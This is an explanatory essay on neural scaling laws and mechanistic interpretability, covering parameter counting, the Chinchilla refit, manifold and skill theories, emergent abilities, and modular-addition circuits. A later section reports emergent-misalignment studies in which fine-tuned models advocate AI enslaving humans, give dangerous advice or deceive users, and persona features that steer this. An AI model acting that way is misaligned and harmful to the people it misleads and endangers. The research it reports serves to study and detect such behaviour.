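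The way researchers count parameters matters for a similar reason. A language model stores a list of numbers for every token in its vocabulary, and Kaplan's team left this embedding table out of N. In small models the table is a large share of the total. The smallest Pythia model has about 70 million parameters, of which only 19 million lie outside the embeddings, while a larger one has 6.9 billion, of which 6.4 billion lie outside. Between these two models, the full count grows about 100-fold and the count without embeddings about 340-fold. Over that range, an exponent of 0.50 for the full count would become about 0.64 for the count without embeddings. Pearce and Song (2024) identified this cause of the discrepancy in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, reproduced the discrepancy in two-layer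 networks by counting the parameters both ways.

Kaplan's curves fitted his own runs well, so nobody could have found the problem by looking at the fit. A fitted exponent includes the effect of anything else that changes with model size. In his runs, the share of parameters in the embedding table and the suitability of the warm-up both changed with size, so the exponent of 0.73 combined their effects with that of size itself. His advice failed when developers applied it to much larger models, where both effects were nearly absent. Porian's team could separate the causes only by changing them, as Woodward's account of explanation would suggest.

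### An error in the correction

Hoffmann's formula was also wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed most of the data from a figure in Hoffmann's paper and refitted the formula. The last three rows of the table are calculated from the constants above them, using the amount of compute that Chinchilla used.

| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
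|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A and α | 406.4 and 0.34 | 482.0 and 0.348 |
| B and β | 410.7 and 0.28 | 2085.4 and 0.366 |
| Growth exponent for model size | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Best model size | 33 billion | 73 billion |
| Best number of tokens per parameter | 93 | 18 |

The published constants contradict the paper's advice of about 20 tokens per parameter. Rounding in the printed exponents accounts for some of the gap between 93 and 20, but not most of it. The new constants agree with both the advice and the paper's other two methods. Hoffmann's team traced the error to the fitting program, which had stopped before it reached the best values. The original confidence intervals were also far too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that intervals of that width would have required more than 600,000 training runs.

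Comparing Cerebras-GPT with Pythia provides a rough outside check. The Pythia model is almost the same size as the 2.7-billion-parameter Cerebras model but was trained on 300 billion tokens instead of 53 billion. Its loss should be lower by 0.160 according to the original constants and by 0.120 according to the corrected ones. The measured difference was 0.114. Some of the agreement with the corrected constants must be luck, because DeepMind used different text and divided it into tokens differently.

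The corrected formula is still a curve fit. Barkeshli and colleagues object that it has little theoretical support and often fits much worse than the alternatives. They prefer to train a small neural network to predict the loss from N and D. The network is more accurate but gives theorists even less to interpret.

They also warn that leaving out E can make an exponent look less than half its actual size. Kaplan's team left it out and got 0.076 for model size, against Hoffmann's 0.34. The two figures conflict less than they seem to, because on Hoffmann's curve with unlimited text, the loss falls from 2.46 at 100 million parameters to 2.04 at a billion, and fitting a power law without E to those two points gives an exponent of 0.08. Anyone proposing a theory of the exponent therefore has to specify whether they mean the exponent fitted with E or without it.

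### The geometry of the data

A photograph with a million pixels could vary in a million ways, but photographs of a mug on a turntable differ only in the mug's angle, so they lie along a one-dimensional curve in the space of possible images. Mathematicians call such a curve, or its counterpart with more dimensions, a manifold. *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) proposes that a trained network places its data on a manifold with a fairly small number of dimensions d, and that a larger network divides the manifold into smaller pieces.

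The exponent follows in three steps, if the function to be learned is smooth:

1. Dividing d dimensions into pieces of width s takes about s^(−d) pieces. If the number of pieces is proportional to N, then s is proportional to N^(−1/d).
2. The network fits a straight-line approximation on each piece. A smooth function departs from a straight line by an amount proportional to s².
3. The excess loss grows with the square of this error, so it is proportional to s⁴, which is N^(−4/d).

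The exponent should therefore be 4/d, or larger if the function has structure that makes it easier to learn. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) extended the argument to the amount of data. As the number of examples D grows, the distance between them on the manifold shrinks in proportion to D^(−1/d), which gives the same exponent. The theory thus predicts that α and β will be about equal. The corrected values, 0.348 and 0.366, fit this prediction better than Hoffmann's originals.

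Bahri and colleagues also describe regimes in which the exponent doesn't depend on the data manifold. When a small model has far more data than it needs, the remaining error comes from chance differences between samples and should shrink as 1/D, whatever the data are. They found exponents close to 1 here across several architectures and datasets. The derivation explains much more than a fitted curve does, because it gives a different exponent for a different regime and identifies where each applies.

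The best tests of the 4/d rule train one network to imitate another, a teacher with random parameters that labels artificial data. The researchers set the number of dimensions, d, by choosing how many inputs the teacher has. This let them intervene on the quantity in the theory, and both teams found exponents close to 4/d as they varied it.

Bahri and colleagues call the relation "less clear" on standard collections of real images. They also found that adding random noise to the images changed the exponent considerably, while merging a hundred image categories into a few broad ones did not. This makes sense if the network learns the shape of the image data and not the labels. However, Sharma and Kaplan define the manifold as depending on both the data and the task, so their version could also have accommodated a change in the exponent after the merger.

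For language, Sharma and Kaplan estimated d from the internal activity of a GPT-type model. Their method compares the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first for a fraction 2^(−d) of the points. They found a dimension of at least 90, whereas an exponent of 0.076 implies 53. The theory allows an exponent larger than 4/90, but the expected equality fails. The discrepancy grows if we use an exponent of 0.34, which implies about 12 dimensions and is arguably the right figure because the theory concerns how the loss approaches its floor. Sharma and Kaplan suggest that language may have special structure, or that the network may lay several manifolds on top of one another and so inflate the measurement. Until someone tests these suggestions separately, they serve only to protect the theory from the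 failed prediction.

Sharma and Kaplan warned that their theory would be tautological for real data without an independent measurement of d. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports a data exponent of about 0.54 for its models of molecules and infers that the data have few dimensions (4/0.54 is about 7). That inference assumes the theory, so it can't count as evidence for the theory.

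### Skills in order of frequency

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) instead assumes that a network's knowledge consists of separate skills, called quanta, such as continuing a numbered list or recalling a particular fact. The paper also assumes that a network either has a skill or lacks it, and that it learns the most frequently useful skills first. Finally, it assumes that usefulness follows a power law, so that the kth skill helps with a share of tokens proportional to k^(−(α+1)).

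A network that has learned the first n skills still makes errors where it needs the others. Adding up the shares of the remaining skills gives an excess loss proportional to n^(−α). If every skill takes the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N, and the exponent for model size is α. Rare skills appear in few examples, so if a network needs a fixed number of examples to learn a skill, n is proportional to D^(1/(α+1)), and the exponent for data is α/(α+1).

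This is always smaller than α, so the theory disagrees with the geometric one about how the two exponents are related. Michaud and colleagues observed that Hoffmann's published exponents were slightly closer to their own prediction than to equality. With α at 0.34, their theory predicts a data exponent of 0.25, and Hoffmann had reported 0.28. After the correction, the prediction is 0.26 and the fitted value is 0.366, so the exponents are no longer closer to their prediction than to equality. Michaud and colleagues had already judged the published exponents too messy to settle the question.

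The theory also predicts that individual skills will appear suddenly even though the average loss falls smoothly, and that the exponent will change if rare skills become more or less common in the data. Michaud and colleagues tested both predictions on an artificial task. Each input began with a code that selected one of 500 puzzles, and the network had to determine whether the sum of three particular bits was odd or even. The researchers made the puzzle frequencies follow a power law. The average loss then followed a power law too, and the networks learned each puzzle quite abruptly.

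When the researchers changed the frequencies, the exponents changed, but not exactly as predicted. With α set to 0.4, the theory predicted that the loss would fall with the number of training steps at an exponent of 0.29, but the measured exponent was 0.45. The networks learned rare puzzles faster than the theory assumes. So the mechanism can produce a scaling law, but the theory's predicted exponents were inaccurate even on data designed to suit it.

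To look for skills in a real language model, the researchers took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well. They grouped tokens for which training would adjust the parameters in similar directions, assuming that such tokens rely on the same skill. Many groups made sense, including one of tokens that continued numerical sequences. The theory predicts that group sizes fall off with rank at a slope of −(α+1). The researchers had measured an α of 0.083 on Pythia, without subtracting a floor, so they expected a slope of −1.08. They found −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2.

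This test was not severe. An α of 0.34 would imply a slope of −1.34, which is also consistent with the measurement. On the artificial puzzles, where the true slope was −1.4, the same grouping method gave about −1.1. Predictions of most tokens in real text also improve gradually as models grow. Michaud and colleagues suggest that these tokens draw on many skills at once, but concede that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation.

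*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) proposes a rival model, "Domino", that keeps the separate skills but changes how networks learn them. According to the paper, the original theory predicts the exponent for model size accurately but usually underestimates the one for training steps, as it did on the puzzles. Domino makes the two exponents equal, which the paper finds fits published results better, though it doesn't claim that the model fully describes scaling.

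### Evidence from 2026

Barkeshli and colleagues cast doubt on the idea that a power law in the loss must come from one in the data. They generated sequences from random walks on a network of about 8,000 points joined by 50,000 random links, and trained small networks of the kind used in language models to predict the next point. Neither the links nor the walks contain a power law, but the loss still followed one, with exponents of about 1.0 for model size and 0.75 for the amount of data. An exponential curve had a mean squared error about 7 times that of the power law for model size and 24 times for the amount of data. Skills may still follow a power law in language, but a scaling law alone is no evidence that they do.

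They also trained networks on increasingly simplified text, down to text in which each token depends only on the one before. The exponent for model size changed steadily with the text's entropy, a measure of its unpredictability, while the exponent for data stayed near 0.5. Both the geometric theory and the skills theory link the two exponents, so neither easily explains this result.

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, came closest to calculating an exponent before looking at the scaling curve. Their theory covers only the effect of more text, and assumes that the model is large enough and well enough trained. It needs two measurements:

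- The correlation between two tokens weakens as the distance n between them grows, in proportion to n^(−b).
- The next token becomes easier to predict as the reader sees more of the preceding text. With n tokens of context, the remaining uncertainty exceeds its floor by an amount proportional to n^(−g).

A sample of D tokens contains random noise proportional to D^(−1/2), so a model can detect correlations only up to the distance n at which their strength, n^(−b), falls to the noise level. This distance is proportional to D^(1/(2b)). If the model quickly learns to use everything within that distance, the excess loss is proportional to D^(−g/(2b)).

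For TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by AI models, b was 0.88 and g was 0.325, giving an exponent of 0.185. For a set of Wikipedia articles, the exponent was 0.141. Both exponents agreed, within their uncertainties, with the losses of models the team trained on increasing amounts of each text. The theory had no free parameters to fit to those losses, and it was tested on two different kinds of text.

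One weakness is that the researchers estimated g from the losses of trained models, because counting every long sequence of tokens is impossible, so the estimate is not fully independent of what they wanted to predict. Several architectures gave nearly the same value, though, which suggests that g is a property of the text. The experiments were also small, and the models could use only a few tens of tokens of context, whereas leading models train on trillions of tokens and can read more than 100,000 at a time.

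The theory does predict where its exponent should stop holding. In the Wikipedia articles, correlations weaken at one rate up to about 32 tokens and at another beyond that. The team used the first rate because its models stayed within that distance. With enough additional text, the usable distance would pass 32 tokens and the exponent should change. The fitted curve alone would give no reason to expect this change.

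Simon, Michaud and colleagues treat predicting exponents in advance as the decisive test for any theory of scaling. They credit Cagnetta's team with recent progress, but judge that no theory can yet predict exponents reliably across realistic settings. They also think the exponents may depend on the architecture and the training method as well as the data. If so, even a complete account of language would not fully explain them.

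### Predictable loss and unpredictable abilities

Loss is an average over a vast number of tokens, and an ability that people care about may affect very few of them. Suppose a skill matters for one token in 100,000 and lowers the loss on that token by 3, so that learning it lowers the average loss by 0.00003. The forecast for the largest Cerebras model was accurate to within 0.5%, but an error of that size would be over 200 times as large as the drop in loss from learning the skill. A nearly perfect forecast of loss can therefore fail to show whether a model will have the skill.

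In 2022, Wei, Tay and colleagues, in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it could not be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. They collected dozens of examples. Versions of GPT-3, for example, scored close to zero on arithmetic problems until they reached 13 billion parameters, and then did much better.

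Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring had caused the jumps. Suppose an answer has five tokens and counts as correct only if all five are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, its expected score is p⁵. As p rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score goes from 3% to 17% to 59%. They predicted that GPT-3's arithmetic would improve smoothly under a score that gives partial credit, and it did. They also found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on a large benchmark appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit. In image-processing networks, they produced apparent jumps by choosing a harsh enough score.

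This was a good test because changing only the score while keeping the same model outputs is a clean intervention. The result shows that many of the reported jumps needn't reflect any jump inside the models. But it doesn't make abilities easy to forecast. People who use a model for arithmetic need the whole answer to be right, and on the steep part of the curve a small error in predicting p produces a large error in the predicted score. If p turns out to be 0.85 rather than 0.9, the score falls from 59% to 44%.

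Scoring also cannot explain every jump. In Michaud's artificial task, the loss on a single puzzle is a smooth measure, yet it stays on a plateau and then drops. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found that performance on some tasks stayed at the level of guessing until a model's overall loss fell below a threshold, even under smoother scores. This makes loss a useful guide to abilities, but researchers must first find the threshold for each task, and they cannot do so using only models whose loss is above it.

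By 2025 the dispute had largely shifted from whether jumps are real to when anyone can predict them. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reviewed existing data and found that performance on tasks scaled predictably in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experiment, such as measuring the loss on different text, could alter the pattern completely. In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Rosie Zhao, Tian Qin and colleagues trained many small models that differed only in their random starting values. On some tasks the models split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed, and the share that succeeded grew gradually with model size. A developer who trains one model of each size would see a sudden jump, partly by luck. Michaud and colleagues had raised the same possibility about abrupt improvements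 on single tokens.

Under the skills theory, researchers could predict when a model will learn a skill by estimating how often that skill would help predict the training text, but nobody yet has a reliable list of skills or their frequencies. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) describes another obstacle, which is that two networks can reach the same loss by different internal methods and then behave differently on inputs unlike their training data. The paper compares AI development to industrial chemistry, where engineers control the ingredients and conditions to get the product they want. AI developers can similarly reach a target loss, but they don't know in advance exactly what properties and abilities the model will have. If two such networks agree on every available test, a researcher can tell them apart only by examining how each one works.

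## What knowledge of a network's internal mechanism adds

Researchers have fully worked out the mechanism of only a few networks, all of them small. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies the best-known one, a network that had learned addition modulo 113. In this arithmetic you subtract 113 from any total of 113 or more, so 60 + 70 gives 17.

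### Adding on a circle

The network is a one-layer transformer, a very small version of the networks behind language models. It takes in two numbers and an equals sign. An attention step gathers information from the two numbers, and a layer of 512 neurons processes it. Each neuron computes a weighted sum and replaces a negative result with zero. The network then scores each of the 113 possible answers and outputs the one with the highest score.

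Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums, with weight decay, which shrinks every parameter a little at each step unless the training data offset this. The network soon got all the training sums right and most of the others wrong. After about 10,000 steps, its accuracy on the other sums rose to nearly 100%. The delay is a typical case of grokking. A memorised list doesn't help with new sums, so the network must have learned something more general, but the accuracy curve doesn't show what it learned.

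Nanda and colleagues found this algorithm in the parameters:

1. The network places each number n on a circle, at the angle 360° × kn/113, and stores the cosine and sine of that angle. It does this for five values of k, called frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
2. It adds the angles α and β of the two inputs by means of the identities cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β and sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β.
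3. For each possible answer, with angle γ, it computes cos(α + β − γ). This equals 1 if the answer's angle matches the total and is lower otherwise.
4. It adds up these cosines over the five frequencies to get the answer's score.

The network never has to subtract 113, because a full turn of the circle leads back to the same point.

At frequency 14, each unit adds 44.6°. In the sum 60 + 70, 60 therefore lies at 156.1° and 70 at 242.1°, ignoring full turns. These angles add up to 398.2°, a full turn plus 38.2°, which is the angle of the right answer, 17. The wrong answer 9 lies at 41.4°, so this frequency alone barely separates the two. The next table shows how the other frequencies help. It weights all five frequencies equally, which is roughly what the network does.

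| Possible answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −2.0 |
| 9 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |

No wrong answer to any of the sums gets a higher total than 2.6, so the correct answer always wins easily.

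### Testing the algorithm from inside

The five cosine terms account for 95% of the variation in the network's 1.4 million scores, which is impressive for a formula with five fitted weights. But a good fit doesn't show that the network uses the formula, because a network could produce such scores in some other way. Nanda and colleagues therefore changed parts of the network and measured the loss on the test sums.

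Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss sharply. Keeping those frequencies and removing nearly everything else lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest had been slightly hurting performance. Replacing 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas, each using a single frequency, raised the loss by 3% and didn't change the accuracy. According to the algorithm, the neurons should influence the scores only through ten quantities, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Blocking those ten raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from guessing evenly among the 113 answers.

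These are interventions in Woodward's sense, and any of them could have shown that the network doesn't use the proposed algorithm. The researchers also examined four networks trained from other random starting values. All four used the same algorithm, but each had its own set of three or four frequencies (2, 9, 19 and 31 in one case). So all five networks add angles, but only the first uses frequency 14.

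*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Nanda's team showed what the layer of neurons produces but not how. The second step needs products of two cosines, which a neuron can't compute directly. The attention step supplies some of these products, but for the rest, the team's account is what Craver would call a mechanism sketch.

### What the accuracy curve leaves out

Between steps 1,400 and 9,400, the losses on both the training and test sums stayed almost flat. Anyone who extrapolated those curves would have predicted that they would stay that way.

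Knowing the algorithm let Nanda and colleagues measure two other quantities. The restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies are kept in the scores, and it shows how well the algorithm works by itself. The excluded loss is the loss on the training sums when those five frequencies are removed. Memorised answers don't depend on a few frequencies, so the excluded loss stays low while the network relies on memory.

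During the flat period, the restricted loss began to fall and the excluded loss rose as the network gradually moved from memorised answers to the algorithm. The algorithm was largely in place by step 9,400, but test accuracy jumped only over the next 4,600 steps, when weight decay removed the memorised answers that had been interfering with the algorithm.

We can also use this account to answer questions about other training conditions. The algorithm needs smaller parameters than the memorised list does, so weight decay favours the algorithm. The networks took much longer to generalise with less weight decay, and never did without weight decay or a similar restraint. With enough training data, the delay disappeared.

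As a forecast, it has two weaknesses. Nanda and colleagues took the five frequencies from the finished network, so nobody could have calculated these measures at step 5,000. They do mention a version that needs no hindsight: compute the excluded loss for each of the 56 distinct frequencies and take the largest. But neither version predicts when the jump will happen, and the researchers concede that they have no general way to do so.

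Grokking may also be rare. Jeffares and van der Schaar describe it as an edge case that occurs mainly with small artificial datasets, and report that attempts to find it in realistic training have failed. They think it has lasting value because it suggests that a sudden jump in performance may hide steady progress that a better measure would reveal.

### A second algorithm for the same task

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks on addition modulo 59. A network with ordinary attention used the algorithm that Nanda's team had found, which they call Clock. A network whose attention was fixed to give both numbers equal weight for every input also placed the numbers on circles and reached perfect accuracy, but it used a different algorithm, which they call Pizza.

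Pizza uses the midpoint between the two inputs. On a 12-hour clock face, 9 + 5 and 12 + 2 both give 2. The midpoint between 9 and 5 lies toward 7 o'clock, and the midpoint between 12 and 2 lies toward 1 o'clock. These directions are opposite, so both midpoints are on the same line through the centre. Each answer has its own line, and the network only has to determine which line the midpoint is on. This requires absolute values, which its neurons can compute easily, but no multiplication.

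The method has a weak spot. The midpoint between 4 and 10 is the centre of the clock, which lies on every line, so it gives no information about the answer. The formulas for the scores show the same thing. With w for the angle of one unit, they are

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

where a and b are the inputs and c is the possible answer. The extra factor in Pizza shrinks towards zero when the inputs lie nearly opposite each other.

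So the two algorithms lead to different predictions about damaged networks. The Pizza and Clock networks were equally accurate when intact. When Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle from the Pizza network, it got only 32.8% of the sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between the inputs, as the formula implies. With its three main circles, it got 91.4% right, because one circle can be accurate at differences where another fails. The Clock network needed only three circles to get every sum right, and its accuracy didn't depend on the difference.

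The comparison also shows how goodness of fit can mislead. In the Pizza network, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in each circle's scores, and the Clock formula for about 75%. Someone who knew only the Clock algorithm might well have taken the 75% as support for it.

Zhong and colleagues could partly predict which algorithm a network would learn. They added a setting that moves attention gradually from fixed to ordinary, and as they raised it, the learned algorithm switched sharply from Pizza to Clock. The switch came at a higher setting in wider networks. But many networks used neither algorithm. All of them reached perfect accuracy, yet only 34% of the one-layer networks and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers arranged the numbers on circles. How the others work is mostly unknown.

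Whether Clock and Pizza count as different explanations depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the various solutions all implement one abstract algorithm. If so, researchers could state a general theory of how networks do modular addition, but they would still need to distinguish Clock from Pizza to predict which sums a damaged network gets wrong.

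### Several explanations of one network

Even for a single network, more than one explanation may pass the usual tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every candidate explanation of certain kinds.

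In one network, 85 different circuits still gave the right outputs every time when the rest of the network was removed. A reading of a circuit assigns a logical operation to each of its neurons, and on average 536 different readings fitted the neurons' activity, giving more than 45,000 explanations in total.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and searching for it in the network. One can compute XOR as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". In a causal test, they changed an intermediate result in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network, and checked that the outputs still agreed. They tried two algorithms and found 159 places in the network where one or the other passed perfectly.

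Larger networks made the problem worse. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations of the first kind from 38 to 910,000. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate. Training a network on up to four tasks at once did reduce the number, probably because the network had less spare capacity for each task.

Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models might not have this problem, but think anyone who claims they don't should show why. They did find 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

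How much this matters depends on the purpose of the explanation. If all the rivals predict the same outputs and the same effects of every change, an engineer can use any of them. But each causal test covers only the neurons named in the explanation being tested, so two explanations that pass their own tests may lead to different predictions about what happens when someone changes other neurons or gives the network an unusual input. Nanda's interventions were more demanding because they included removing everything the explanation left out.

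### Measuring an explanation by a proof

Compact proofs, which did best in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's comparison of methods, provide a way to calculate how good an explanation is. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried them on small networks that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*.

The simplest way to prove how accurate such a network is would be to run it on all 16.8 million possible inputs. This proof is exact but very long, and it requires no understanding of the network. A shorter proof has to skip most of the inputs, which requires at least a partial explanation of how the network works. The proof must assume the worst about anything the explanation doesn't cover, so a good explanation allows a short proof that still guarantees high accuracy.

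The network's attention step gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next smaller one, and the network copies the number with the most weight. If the two largest numbers are 41 and 40, 41 gets about 77% of the attention. Gross and colleagues tried 102 ways of turning this mechanism into a proof, on 151 trained networks. The table shows averages for four of them.

| Proof | Operations needed | Guaranteed accuracy |
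|---|---|---|
| Runs every input | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 99.9% |
| Checks only inputs with at most three different numbers | 3.4 × 10⁷ | 95.3% |
| Also uses the way attention depends on size | 2.1 × 10⁶ | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder estimates | 2.1 × 10⁶ | 34.9% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. It relies on the fact that if such a network is right on certain simpler inputs made from the same numbers, it must also be right on the original input. The third proof saves much more work but loses a quarter of the guarantee, because attention doesn't follow the size rule exactly. In networks that followed the rule more closely, proofs of the same length guaranteed more, which is some evidence that the method measures how faithful an explanation is as well as how clever the proof is.

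The obstacle for larger networks is that small errors add up. Suppose an explanation is off by one unit, in a random direction, for each of 100 components. The errors mostly cancel, and the total is typically off by about 10. But unless someone can show why they cancel, a proof has to allow for an error of 100. This gap grows even faster when components multiply each other's outputs. Gross and colleagues had this problem with only three matrices. They simplified each one slightly, and the worst-case error for the product was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed nothing useful. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel.

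People have so far written these proofs by hand, which *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies as another bottleneck. The paper proposes building them from crosscoders, which describe a network's activity through features shared by several layers. A guarantee also covers only what someone can define precisely, which is easy for "outputs the largest number" but not for "gives no harmful advice".

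### Insecure code and harmful answers

Nobody has an explanation as complete as Nanda's for anything a large language model does. But researchers can find single internal features that affect an important behaviour, such as emergent misalignment.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with a response whose code had a security flaw that the response didn't mention. The data covered no other subject. Afterwards the model sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice to people who asked harmless questions. On eight questions the researchers chose, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, while none of the original GPT-4o's were. On a larger set of questions that the team had registered in advance, the rate was about 6%.

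Two control experiments narrowed down the cause. The effect didn't appear after training on secure code, or after training on the same insecure code when the user had requested it for a computer security class. So the flawed code wasn't enough by itself, and it mattered whether the model was deceiving the user.

Before publishing, the team showed AI safety researchers a list of possible results that included the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers found the real results highly surprising. This suggests that no widely held theory of training predicted the effect, although rating surprise isn't the same as making a forecast.

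Within months, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offered an explanation. To predict text from the internet, a language model has to imitate many kinds of writers and characters, some of them malicious. According to the paper, training on bad code strengthens internal features that represent such characters, and these features influence answers on every subject. OpenAI researchers used a sparse autoencoder to compare the model's internal activity before and after the training. One feature, which they call the "toxic persona", had an especially strong effect. Adding it to a normal model's activity made the model give misaligned answers, and suppressing it in a misaligned model improved the answers.

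The paper also reports results that an explanation limited to code would not predict. Training on wrong answers in many other fields had the same effect as training on insecure code. A small amount of further training on harmless examples, even on unrelated subjects, reversed the misalignment. The toxic persona feature sometimes revealed that a training procedure was producing a misaligned model before the model's answers did. The restricted loss had the same kind of advantage over the accuracy curve.

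*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) extended the finding to four other models with public parameters. Strengthening a single feature in a normal model made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned, and changing a single feature in a misaligned model brought it back almost to normal. The researchers then searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found stories about villains, domination and harmful agents.

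*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies the persona directions before any misaligned model exists. This answers the objection that researchers who look for a difference in a misaligned model are bound to find one, and that it may be a side effect. The paper also compares the persona directions with random ones, because a large enough push in any direction can disrupt a model. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used the original model's internal activity on each test question to predict how misaligned the answers would be after the harmful training. Misalignment varies greatly across questions, so predicting it for each question is a more demanding test than predicting an average rate.

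The interpretation is less certain than the effects. Researchers name a feature after the texts that activate it most, and the experiments would have come out the same under another name. Earlier work had trouble separating a malicious character from a style of writing, and *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tries to separate them. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) suggests a rival account, in which the harmful training damages the model's ability to keep different characters apart. It proposes an experiment that could distinguish the two accounts by giving a model the harmful training while forcing it to keep its characters distinct. If the model still becomes misaligned, the damage isn't necessary for misalignment.

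A feature that can produce a behaviour may be only one of several causes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes this as a general weakness of mechanistic explanations, because researchers who have found one pathway usually can't tell whether there are others. Most methods for finding circuits also explain the choice of only a single token, but a deceptive answer may be hundreds of tokens long. According to the review, there is a clear gap between such explanations and any guarantee of safety.

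### Does safety depend on this kind of understanding?

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Eliezer Yudkowsky argue that developers grow AI systems instead of designing them, and so don't understand how they work. Engineers can usually learn from accidents, but Soares and Yudkowsky believe that a system much more capable than people might leave no chance to learn, so its makers would need to understand how it works before they run it.

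Emergent misalignment supports part of this. The model did what its training rewarded, and a developer who tested only its code would not have found the harmful answers. But researchers discovered these answers by asking the model questions, and only then knew what to look for inside it, so the internal explanation didn't help them anticipate the behaviour. They also learned a good deal about the cause from the control experiment with the security class, without examining the model's internals.

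A common reply to Soares is that developers replace their models every few months, and a mechanism found in one model may not exist in the next. Biderman and colleagues observe that most studies of circuits look at a single model, often at a single moment in its training. When researchers find a circuit in the smallest version of GPT-2, they usually don't know whether the next larger version has it too. Even within the same model, a second sparse autoencoder trained from a different random start can find a different list of features. In Zhong's networks, one change to the attention was enough to produce a different algorithm.

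Other mechanisms have been more consistent across models. All 151 of Gross's networks picked the largest number in the same way, and persona features appear in models from several developers. Biderman and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Tigges and colleagues that followed circuits through training and across model sizes and found that the general mechanisms stayed consistent. Nanda's five networks also fit this pattern, which supports Biderman and colleagues' advice to leave fine details out of a mechanism's description. Researchers still have to check in each case whether a mechanism carries over.

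Checking a network for a known mechanism is much easier than discovering a new one. Once Zhong and colleagues understood Clock and Pizza, they could sort hundreds of networks automatically with two simple measurements. In the same way, a developer can look for a toxic persona feature in each new model. But such checks only find known mechanisms. If a new model gives harmful answers for another reason, the persona feature may look normal, and the developer will have to notice the problem in the model's behaviour.

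The reply is therefore a good argument against relying on old explanations, but it doesn't show that Soares is wrong about what safety requires. If he is right, developers would have to understand each new model before running it, and nobody has yet done that for even one large model.

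## When a finding carries over to a new situation

Developers can't observe a new model under every condition it will be used in, so they rely on tests, smaller models and older ones. Toxicologists have the same problem. They can't test a suspected carcinogen on people, so they feed it to rats. The results may not carry over, because some of the differences between rats and people affect which substances cause cancer.

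Steel (2008), in *Across the boundaries*, asks how an inference from rats to people could be justified. Toxicologists have to know that the two species are alike in the ways that matter for the substance they are testing. It seems they could learn that only by finding out how the substance affects people, and then they wouldn't need the rats. Steel calls this the extrapolator's circle.

One way to avoid the circle is to assume that a finding carries over unless we know of a reason it shouldn't. Steel calls this simple induction. Trott, in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, points out that this rule oddly allows us to extrapolate more freely the less we know about the two cases, because we then know of fewer differences between them.

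### Comparing the stages most likely to differ

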